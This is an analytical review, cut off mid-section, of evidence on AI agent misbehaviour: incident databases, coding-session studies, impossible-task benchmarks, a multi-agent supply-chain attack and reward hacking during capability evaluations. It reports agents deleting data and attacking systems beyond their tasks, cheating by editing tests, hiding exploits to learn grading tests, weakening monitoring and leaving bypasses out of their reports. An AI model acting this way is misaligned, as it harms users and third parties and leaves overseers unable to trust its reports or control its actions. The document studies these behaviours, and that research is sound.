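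But neither trend measures how much people were using agents. Suppose, for illustration, that people ran one million agent sessions in the first month, which produced the 65 incidents, and five million in the last month. If the agents behaved exactly as before, we would expect 325 incidents in the last month, close to the 319 observed. Complaints about AI could have grown far more slowly, because most of them may have nothing to do with agents. Agent use may have grown during this period, which included the launch of OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, and several new models for agentic coding.

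The comparison also doesn't rule out a change in the quality of reports. Once people learn that screenshots of misbehaving agents attract attention, they may post fuller evidence, and more of their posts will score 5 or above. The researchers' statistical tests give a probability far below one in a billion that chance alone would produce so large an increase, but the tests can't distinguish between the possible causes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list greater capability, wider use, changes in reporting and changes in propensity, and write that their method can't reliably track propensity over time.

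The Observatory's later counts make a steady upward trend less likely. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. That is 5.3 incidents a day in June and 9.9 in July, compared with 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. Unless the Observatory changed its method in between, recorded incidents fell by about half after March and then recovered.

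IT之家 also reports a total of 1,664 incidents for 2026 so far. If that total runs to the end of July, the five months before June averaged 240 incidents each, so the apparent doubling in July is relative to an unusually quiet June. News of the Hugging Face attack broke in July and may have prompted people to post experiences they would not otherwise have shared.

The label on these counts can also mislead. According to the British newspaper Eastern Eye, the Observatory calls something a loss-of-control incident if there is clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. One of the original cases was a coding agent that twice falsely confirmed it had saved some files, which is much less serious than loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's sense.

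Other compilers get very different totals. The AI Incident Database, which covers many kinds of harm from AI, added 148 entries from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Observatory counted 464 incidents in June and July alone. The OECD's automated monitor of AI news groups more than 300 incidents under one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Adding these totals together would be meaningless because the databases don't count the same thing.

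The Observatory is still useful for showing what happens outside tests. In one case, an AI coding tool at Amazon's cloud division decided to delete and rebuild a computing environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. In another, an agent whose proposed code a software project had rejected published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected it. This was the only incident to score 8, and none scored 9. The researchers warn that the cases with the most serious harm, including the outage, could result from incompetence rather than scheming. People are more likely to post about a dramatic mistake than a deception they never noticed, so the selection problem also affects severity.

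### Cases where the number of runs is known

Supporters of incident data can reply that for some incidents, the total number of runs is known. AISI reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The runs were not independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left online. Such dependence usually means that the data contain less information than the same number of independent runs would. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 40 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3% to 21%. The figure of 40 is illustrative, because nobody has published an estimate of how strongly the runs influenced one another.

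The average also depends on which models AISI ran. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. At that rate, if all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 26 would have included unsanctioned actions. Five of the other models had no incidents, but they had only 44 runs between them. Even if those five shared one rate, that result would be compatible with a rate as high as about 8%.

The denominator also comes from a selected test. AISI published these figures in an incident report, which it would have had no reason to write if nothing had gone wrong. The 8.2% is therefore the rate for one test that went badly, and AISI's rate across all its tests could be much lower.

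*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoids this problem by starting with ordinary work instead of a known incident. The researchers examined 8,600 sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from their own use of coding agents. Claude Opus 5 read each session and looked for monitor evasion (weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission) and overselling (giving the user a misleadingly good picture of the work).

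The researchers counted a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had significant consequences. In one example, an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool and got only empty replies. It invented an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions in a file for other agents to follow. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

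These are some of the best available figures on how often agents misbehave in real use, but the checks behind them probably catch false alarms better than missed cases. While developing the scoring rules, the researchers had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against every case flagged as severe. It did not challenge the result for sessions in which the first model had found nothing. The researchers also warn that comparisons between models are unreliable, because each model worked on a different set of sessions and the sets were not chosen at random.

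The rates give some idea of how much public counts leave out. If people ran just one million coding sessions a month, a rate of 1.9% would mean 19,000 severe cases of monitor evasion. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents of all kinds in July. The definitions differ and the number of sessions is invented, but probably only a tiny fraction of cases reach the public record. If so, a small change in how willing people are to post could double the count without any change in the agents.

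### Reading more of the logs

The most direct remedy is to have AI systems read the full logs of every run, as in the coding study, instead of waiting for an alert or a complaint. This removes much of the bias towards incidents that someone happened to notice, and it gives the total number of runs needed to calculate a rate. But AI readers also miss things, as METR found when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, so people would need to read a random sample of the runs that the AI had cleared. If they found serious cases in 1% of that sample, they could estimate that the AI had missed serious cases in about 1% of all the runs it cleared.

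Log review can't find actions that the logs don't record, and it becomes less useful if an agent's written reasoning stops reflecting what it is doing. It also doesn't correct for some models having had more opportunities than others to behave in unintended ways. To compare two models fairly, testers would have to put both in the same situations, with the same tools and instructions, and read both sets of logs equally closely.

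### Independent investigation

METR wants companies to log all incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks these researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. All this could take weeks or months, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI.

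Running the models again would be especially valuable, because investigators could recreate the situation hundreds of times and measure how often an agent overstepped. But even a thorough investigation wouldn't make the original incident representative. If companies investigate only their worst cases, the results will explain why those cases happened, but the systematic log will still be needed to show how common they are.

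Independence also depends on who controls publication. METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from agents' reasoning, but could publish only thirty. Besides making redactions, OpenAI commented on the draft, and METR changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response. There is no sign that these changes hid an important finding, but a company that can end the cooperation at any time has some influence over an investigator even if it never uses a formal veto.

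### What an incident report should contain

Investigators also need comparable records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, August 2025) proposes a framework that borrows from methods for investigating human error in aviation and other industries. It sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses, such as its training and scaffold. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

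The Hugging Face attack had causes in all three groups. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and collaboration, which is a system factor. The impossible tasks and the shared package server were contextual factors. The agents made a cognitive error in believing that a scorer would check how they obtained their flags. Separating the causes this way also helps with the opportunity filter, because an analyst can see which incidents depended on an unusual situation and which might recur almost anywhere.

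The framework requires logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools. Public incident databases rarely have these. Ezell and colleagues note that the databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. They therefore recommend that companies keep more information than they publish and give it to investigators on request. This seems a reasonable compromise, since logs can contain users' private data, but it works only if investigators have the authority to request the information.

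### Reporting duties

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also called for reports on the chain of events and an analysis of root causes. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, the EU had not yet explained how companies should carry out that analysis or what information they should use.

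A legal duty to disclose makes disclosure depend less on a company's goodwill, which would make comparisons between developers somewhat fairer if they interpret the duty in the same way. But a rule limited to serious incidents would probably miss episodes such as o1-preview's use of the open interface, which did no reported harm. The OECD uses "incident" for an event that causes harm and "hazard" for one that could plausibly lead to harm. Nuclear regulators learned much from hazards, so a register of only serious AI incidents would leave out much of the evidence that the nuclear method relies on.

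A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. A short reporting deadline would not have revealed Anthropic's April breach any sooner, because Anthropic did not know about it until it went through its logs in July.

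## The objection that the tests themselves provoke the behaviour

If the tests caused the behaviour, even a complete record of incidents would be weak evidence about danger. In most of the serious cases, testers told an agent to hack, turned off filters that might have stopped it, and gave it a task that it couldn't finish, or thought it couldn't finish, by permitted means. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American. In her view, talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind the incidents, and the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to do harm.

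Someone can accept every fact in the incident reports and still hold that an agent's conduct under these test conditions is poor evidence of what it would do while repairing software or booking travel. An OpenAI spokesperson made much the same point about AISI's hacking test, saying its conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". The software developer Simon Willison, quoting AISI's technical report, found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had opened the internet connection and disabled the filters.

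### Test conditions in the main cases

Most of the missing safeguards were cyber classifiers, which are filters that developers add to block dangerous hacking.

| Case | Told to hack? | Safeguards | Could the agent finish as intended? | Other features of the set-up | Told of the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and the flag, 2024 | Yes | Model lacked its final safety training | No, the target never started | Host's control interface left open | No instruction reported |
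| AI Scientist's time limit, 2024 | No | Minimal sandboxing | Not within the limit, as the code stood | – | Not in the released prompts |
| OpenAI's spreadsheet task, May 2026 | No | Not reported | No, it needed internet access | Package server shared by many agents | Not reported |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Yes | Classifiers off for GPT-5.6 Sol | Many agents could not | The same kind of shared server, and tens of thousands of agents | Yes |
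| Anthropic's three breaches, from April 2026 | Yes | Some filters off | Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its target | Accidental internet access | No, and the prompts described a simulation |
| AISI's hacking test, July 2026 | Yes | Classifiers off | In some runs, yes | Deliberate internet access, some faulty prompts | No |

The instruction to hack, though the most obvious explanation, can't be the only one, because the agents that edited a time limit and filled in a spreadsheet had no such instruction. Every row includes some kind of obstacle to the task, which makes obstacles a better candidate.

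The table can't establish causes, though, because it contains only runs that went wrong. Every hacking test includes an instruction to hack, so the instruction appears in every incident from those tests, whether or not it contributed. To find out what a condition does, researchers have to compare runs with and without it.

### Impossible tasks in ExploitGym

The strongest reason to apply the objection to the Hugging Face attack is the number of tasks that may have been impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that agents cannot exploit 30 to 40% of its targets through the intended vulnerability, which would be roughly 270 to 360 of its 898 tasks.

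The agents that found the message board usually had impossible tasks. METR adds that the subject of the tasks drew them to the package server, because an agent that has to exploit a flaw in existing software often thinks of downloading another version of it. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents at about the same time, which was enough for large joint projects. A person using one agent to tidy a spreadsheet could not produce anything like this by accident, but a company running thousands of agents on shared servers might.

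Still, an impossible task was not enough by itself to make an agent use the board, since most agents that had one apparently never did. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, between 6,000 and 8,000 would have had an impossible target, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. The figure of 20,000 is a guess at the low end of "tens of thousands", and some agents may have run out of budget before they found the board.

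### Creating a behaviour and revealing it

A test condition can reveal a behaviour that the agent already tends towards and would show wherever it met a similar obstacle. It can also create a behaviour that the agent shows only because of something peculiar to the test, such as an order to hack or the belief that its targets aren't real.

This matters for prediction because the rate of a behaviour in ordinary use depends on how often the triggering condition occurs there:

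r = q × b + (1 − q) × u

The overall rate of the behaviour in ordinary work is r = qb + (1 − q)u, where q is the share of ordinary runs in which something blocks the task, b is the rate of the behaviour in blocked runs, and u is the rate in the rest. A test built from impossible tasks can at best estimate b. If blocking the task only reveals the behaviour, b will be about the same in ordinary work, and the analyst just needs to find q. If the test creates the behaviour, the measured b is wrong for ordinary work, and knowing q won't correct it.

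### Ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents misbehave when nobody has asked them to hack. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file, running a script or fetching data from a researcher's website. They simulated an ordinary error, such as a missing file or a web address that returned "404 not found", and compared these runs with runs of the same jobs without the error. Most runs used GPT-5 in one of four agent systems. Smaller sets of runs used other OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20, and a pilot used Claude Opus 4.8.

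An AI model read each transcript and looked for 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour, including searching private files, weakening security settings, contacting strangers and making false claims about the result. It found at least one behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with errors (65%). In 406 successful runs without errors, it found one of medium severity (about 0.25% of runs) and none of high severity. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap a little, because including only successful runs leaves out agents that struggled for other reasons, but no plausible correction would remove a gap this large.

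The effect depended heavily on the kind of error. The next table adds up the counts that Jha and colleagues published for GPT-5 in the four agent systems.

| Error | Runs | Medium- or high-severity behaviours | Behaviours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| File needs administrator rights | 72 | 210 | 2.92 |
| Permission denied | 72 | 151 | 2.10 |
| Website limits the number of requests | 72 | 141 | 1.96 |
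| File missing | 72 | 132 | 1.83 |
| Web page not found | 480 | 464 | 0.97 |
| Software component missing | 72 | 6 | 0.08 |
| Web page lacks the requested details | 72 | 4 | 0.06 |

Two of the seven errors had almost no effect on GPT-5, so an obstacle alone does not make it misbehave. Perhaps those two gave the agent no obvious barrier to get around. The overall figure of 65% would have been quite different with another mix of errors.

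The objection also depends on what counts as unsafe. In the tests where a file needed administrator rights, the user had asked the agent to open it, and the system let the agent take those rights without a password after permission was denied. A user might find that helpful, but Jha and colleagues count privilege escalation as subverting a security boundary. Their counts also include plans that agents never carried out. The AI grader agreed with human experts on 96.5% of the behaviour labels they checked, so the grading was consistent, but the labels could still be too strict.

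Other cases are harder to excuse. In their final reports to the user, agents across all the models omitted 41% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours they had successfully carried out. In the pilot, a Claude agent stopped after discovering that a network block was causing its error. A setting that makes the agent persist towards a goal then prompted it to continue, and the agent got around the block. It saved instructions for doing so in a memory that later agents would read. It told the user about the bypass but not about the saved instructions.

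In one trial run, a GPT-5.2 agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it went through the researcher's public code collection and read every text file there. One contained a safety benchmark with requests for help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security. The agent probably meant no harm, but persistence can lead to bad outcomes in ordinary use even without a hostile goal.

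If one ordinary run in 20 had errors like those in the study, an invented figure, the formula would put the share of unsafe runs at 0.05 × 65% + 0.95 × 0.25%, or about 3.5%. The calculation mainly shows that nearly all the unsafe runs would come from the few with errors, so an evaluator who tested only solvable tasks would miss them.

### Unsolvable coding tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests a narrower kind of misbehaviour, but one that is harder to dispute. It takes tasks from two established coding benchmarks and makes them unsolvable by altering the automatic tests. For example, the specification requires a function to return 2, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

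GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which involve repairs to real software projects, but on only 2.9% of those adapted from LiveCodeBench, which are short self-contained problems. Both sets had the same kind of alteration. The agent had more tools and files to work with in the SWE-bench tasks, so greater opportunity to cheat may explain much of the difference.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the instructions on a set of LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests contradicted each other. All four versions told the agent in capital letters not to modify the tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest version, which asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Its rate fell to 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain the problem if the tests were flawed, and not to write code just to get past them. OpenAI's o3 cheated more than 85% of the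 time with the two loosest versions and 33% with the strictest.

Stricter wording helped much less on the harder SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a human reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's fell much less.

These results partly support the objection, because the same model can go from cheating almost always to almost never when the instructions change. But they don't imply that cheating is rare in ordinary use. Few people tell a coding assistant what to do if the tests contradict the specification, so the looser instructions are probably closer to everyday practice than the strict ones.

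The models in this study date from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. Later work by Jha and colleagues suggests the general problem persisted in later models, though that work measured different behaviour.

### Explicit prohibitions

AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. It said "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend. If a one-sentence instruction would have stopped an agent from trying to deceive a software maintainer, the incident is much less worrying as a sign of what agents will do when given clear rules.

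The other evidence on prohibitions is mixed. In ImpossibleBench, Claude models openly broke the rule against modifying tests, and this accounted for more than 79% of each model's cheating on one set of tasks. OpenAI's agents in July also broke a clear rule about which vulnerability to use. That rule may have made things worse, because the agents expected the scorer to enforce it and so looked for ways to deceive the scorer. A rule gives a persistent agent a reason to hide what it did if the agent has no acceptable way to report that a task is impossible.

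OpenAI found that break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with customers' instructions and software. This is the strongest piece of evidence for the objection, because the model stayed the same. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, so the result does not show whether the instructions, the software or something else caused the drop. A hundredfold reduction can also leave many incidents. If the rate fell from 5% to 0.05%, a million similar runs would still produce 500 break-ins.

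### A reconstruction of the July attack

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt simplified versions of four steps in OpenAI's incident, using imitation services and simulated fellow agents. In the first, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet without the internet access it needed. The other three tested whether agents would ask others for help, share ways around the restrictions, and use what others had shared to reach an outside system. Every task was impossible, and the researchers ran publicly available models 64 times on each step. The providers' safety filters kept them from using the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models consistently.

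In the last step, agents very often went beyond the scope of the task but seldom asked other agents for help. The researchers then told the model, in one added line of instructions, that it had been trained to collaborate with other agents when useful, and requests for help became much more common. OpenAI had actually trained its internal research model to collaborate, so the result supports the idea that this training contributed to the message board.

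The models also differed greatly under identical conditions. In the test of sharing, GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents in 2% of runs, while GLM 5.3, a later version from the same developer, did so in 92% and often shared what it had found. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and five other models never did. The behaviour therefore depends partly on the model and not only on the test, but these results don't show that a model would act the same way outside a test.

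GLM 5.2 also seemed to have learned some limits better than others. In the spreadsheet task, it expressed concern about making up data in 47 of 64 runs. It expressed reservations about hacking in two runs, and went ahead both times. Slocum and colleagues warn that their simple environments may have raised the rates, because an agent with few options will concentrate on those it has. Since they did not include solvable versions of the tasks, their results can't show how much the tasks' impossibility contributed.

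### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also act differently because it thinks somebody is testing it, which could bias the evidence in either direction. An agent that believes its targets are imaginary may do things it would avoid if they were real, but one that believes people are watching may behave unusually well.

Anthropic's three breaches only partly fit the first possibility. Two of the models acted on the belief that their targets were simulated, but Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was a real company. In AISI's most serious case, the agent appeared to believe, wrongly, that the open-source project it attacked was connected to its task.

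Slocum and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their task seemed to be a test. Most commonly, the agents thought someone was checking whether they would make up data when the task was impossible. The next most common belief was that the test measured ability or creative problem-solving, and in one example this second belief encouraged GLM 5.2 to try more inventive hacks. The researchers do not think suspicion of being tested is the main explanation for the behaviour, and they note that OpenAI's agents also knew they were taking ExploitGym.

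In one part of their experiment, the test clearly created the behaviour. Some agents broke into the service that ran the experiment, read the scoring code, concluded that asking other agents for help would raise their scores, and changed their behaviour accordingly. The researchers had to exclude those runs because asking for help was the misbehaviour they wanted to measure. But breaking into the service was also unintended, and more serious than posting a request.

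In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that models sometimes misbehave because they detect that safety researchers hope to find misbehaviour. In one experiment, the team told several models that they were helping real users, then asked whether the exchange was a test. The models still said yes in 15 to 55% of cases, and more often when the text was written like a researcher's, with technical vocabulary and citations. So testers can't remove a model's suspicion just by saying that a situation is real.

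This is only indirect evidence about the July incidents. Baek and colleagues mostly studied answers to written prompts, not agents working for days with tools. They also found that their methods for examining a model's internal activity could not distinguish a wish to please researchers from deliberate scheming. A wish to please seems unlikely to explain why an agent deceived a scorer it expected to punish it, although the agent might have thought its testers wanted clever hacking.

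A model may react to signs of a test because it has picked up accidental patterns, or because it pursues different aims in different settings. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these two cases look identical if one observes only behaviour inside the evaluation, so more runs of the same test won't distinguish them.

Researchers can at least make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes a set-up in which none of the models tested could reliably distinguish test runs from real deployment data. That is a better standard than telling a model that it is deployed, but it may be difficult to meet in AISI's own hacking tests. In another experiment, AISI found that an agent could work out from its surroundings and its knowledge of AISI that it was in a sandboxed AISI evaluation.

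### Replies from ordinary work

People who take the incidents seriously can reply that the conditions said to make the tests artificial are common in ordinary work. Files go missing, passwords expire, websites go down, and employers ask for things that can't be done. An agent that responds by looking for a way around the restriction is a problem wherever it does so. Reports from actual use suggest that this also happens outside tests. The study of coding sessions found severe weakening of monitoring or review in 1.9% of one public dataset.

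Jha and colleagues also cite well-known complaints from users. In July 2025, a user reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted an entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. In February 2026, a director of AI alignment at Meta described how an OpenClaw agent had deleted her emails. These cases show that agents can do damage in ordinary use, but the deletions may have been mistakes, so they are weaker evidence that agents knowingly break rules to finish a task. Neither case approaches the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

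AISI's runs are more direct evidence against this objection. In some, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's scope. In others, the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The behaviour therefore doesn't require an impossible task. AISI's public summary doesn't give the number of runs of each kind, so the size of the effect is unknown. The solvable runs still had open internet access, disabled filters and a hard hacking challenge.

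Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave Scientific American a different argument. Similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, even though all of them have very strong financial reasons to prevent it. He takes this as a sign that the behaviour is hard to remove rather than a quirk of one company's training. The argument has some merit, but the developers also share testing methods. If they all use hard hacking tasks with the filters off, that could partly explain why the incidents are similar.

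### A comparison that would separate the explanations

To tell whether a test creates or reveals a behaviour, researchers would have to vary the obstacle and the signs of a test independently, keeping the model, tools and budget the same. The percentages below are invented to show what each explanation would predict.

| Runs assigned at random | If the test mostly reveals the behaviour | If the test mostly creates it |
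|---|---|---|
| Looks like a test, solvable | 2% | 2% |
| Looks like a test, blocked | 40% | 40% |
| Looks like ordinary work, solvable | 1% | 1% |
| Looks like ordinary work, blocked | 35% | 2% |

Only the last row distinguishes the explanations. Most of the serious incidents come from blocked tasks that look like tests, where both explanations predict the same result, so collecting more of these incidents won't show which is right. *Agent Meltdowns* comes closest to supplying evidence for the two rows on ordinary work, and it found that blocking had a large effect. But most of the behaviour it recorded was far milder than breaking into another company.

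Researchers could add three more conditions, each applied in a random half of the runs: the instruction to hack, an explicit prohibition on hacking, and a way to report an impossible task. They would also need to check that models could not tell the supposedly ordinary runs from real ones. Otherwise, a low rate in the last row might only mean that the models behaved well because they had noticed the test.

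A few dozen runs would be enough to detect a difference as large as 35% against 2%, but the most serious behaviour is likely to be much rarer. Even if 3,000 independent runs produced no case, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers also can't let an agent attack a real company, so they have to build an imitation, and a capable agent may realise it is fake.

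Developers could get around this last problem by using records of ordinary work. When a service that agents depend on goes down, it blocks thousands of tasks. A developer could compare how its agents behaved during the outage with how they behaved on the same kinds of task the day before. Because the outage wasn't a test, the agents would have no signs of one to notice, but only the developer would have the logs.

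## Whether autonomy scores predict which models have incidents

Even if the incidents are good outcome data, and leaving aside whether they lead to catastrophe, researchers still have to find out whether autonomy scores predict them. It helps to write the chance that a run contains a completed incident as

I = o × a × s

where o is the chance that the run gives the agent an opportunity to go out of bounds, a is the chance that the agent makes an attempt if it has the opportunity, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. This adds opportunity to Bouke's formula for an escape. Multiplying the factors is exact, because each one is conditional on the one before it.

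An autonomy score mainly measures how good an agent is at finishing difficult work, so it should track s best. The next table uses invented numbers to show how badly such a score can mislead.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 16 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Chance of an opportunity (o) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of an attempt (a) | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of success (s) | 90% | 50% | 20% |
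| Incidents per 10,000 runs | 9 | 50 | 60 |

The time horizons rank the models correctly by success but in reverse order by incidents. If failed attempts also count as incidents, s drops out of the formula, the models have 10, 100 and 300 incidents per 10,000 runs, and the error gets worse.

Operators can also change the ranking without changing the models. If they trust model A with internet access and its chance of an opportunity rises to 80%, it will have 72 incidents per 10,000 runs, more than either of the others. Similarly, o1-preview, which OpenAI had rated Low on autonomy, may have been able to reach its host because an open interface gave it the opportunity and made success easy.

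Capability could also raise or lower o and a. An agent that can finish 90% of its tasks by permitted means gets stuck a fifth as often as one that can finish 50%, so it has less reason to look for another way. But people give better agents longer jobs and wider access, and a more capable agent may notice a way around a restriction that a weaker one would miss. So we can't work out from the formula alone whether incidents should rise with scores.

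### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

A score is an even worse predictor if the behaviour it is meant to predict has already affected it. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was later one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. METR detected a higher rate of cheating (essentially reward hacking) than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

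METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of METR's tasks |

The choice also changes Sol's rank. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026). If cheating counts as success, Sol moves far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

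A simplified example shows how this affects a correlation. Suppose three models could each solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly and differ only in how often they cheat. They cheat on easy and hard tasks alike, and cheating always works.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which it cheats | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Tasks it solves honestly | 60 | 54 | 42 |
| Score if cheating counts as failure | 60% | 54% | 42% |
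| Score if cheating counts as success | 60% | 64% | 72% |
| Score if testers discard the cheating | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If an analyst treats each act of cheating as an incident, the correlation between scores and incidents is −1 under the first scoring rule and +1 under the second. Under the third rule it is undefined, because the scores don't vary. The models are equally capable, so both perfect correlations come entirely from the scoring. The same act counts toward both the predictor and the outcome, a problem called criterion contamination.

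Discarding the cheating attempts gives the right answer here only because the models cheat on easy and hard tasks alike. If all 30 of model C's cheating attempts were on tasks it couldn't solve, it would have solved 60 of the remaining 70 and scored 86%. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

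Using separate tasks for the score and for the incidents removes the direct overlap, but an agent that cheats on one set will often cheat on the other, so testers also need to keep cheating out of the score, for example by reading the runs. METR says the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the difference between two models' scores could come from how each responds to that wording.

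### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

The incidents are a poor basis for comparing models because the models didn't have equal opportunities to cause them. Experiments can give models equal opportunities, although they don't produce incidents in the strict sense. AISI published the most relevant experiment, which it built from real incidents, in September 2026.

AISI placed agents in a difficult simulated hacking test where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of everything the agents did, so they couldn't reach any real system. AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers. The main outcome AISI measured was a completed supply-chain attack, in which the agent gets malicious code into software that other people use. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none,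 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits the first two percentages is 48 each, which would mean 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. These counts are reconstructed from the percentages, not published. If they are right and the runs were independent, two models with the same underlying attack rate would differ by at least this much only about six times in 1,000. So the two models probably behaved differently in this simulation.

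Astra is also clearly better at hacking than Sol. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra took control of the target in all 11 completed runs, while Sol failed every time. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This measures long, unaided work, though it isn't a time horizon.

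The Zero Energy score is also flawed, because a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Some of the models' success therefore depended on an unintended route, though this route stayed within the simulated network.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a second test that doesn't depend on that router. The test, FrontierCyber, is a set of attacks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weakness. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and Sol solved 14%. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra solved 86 of all 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra therefore ranks first on both outside scores, and it also has the highest rate of supply-chain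 attacks.

Other comparisons of the same two models give the opposite result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests in which Sol behaved much worse.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a planted server outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or blocked request | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
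| Followed improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Received severe flags on matched coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 of 54,218 | 34 of 54,218 |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |

The planted server was part of a test OpenAI developed after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag in an internal package server that wasn't the assigned target. Getting this flag required about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. In the formula, this test sets o to 1 and measures a. Sol made a substantial attack on the server in more than half of its runs. Astra never did, even though it was nearly always stuck, legitimately solving the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

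For the matched coding tasks, OpenAI took old conversations between its staff and its coding agents and had both models continue from the same 54,218 points. An AI system simulated the results of the models' actions, and a monitor rated the severity of their behaviour. The severe cases included deleting stored data without asking and disabling monitoring.

### Why the comparisons disagree

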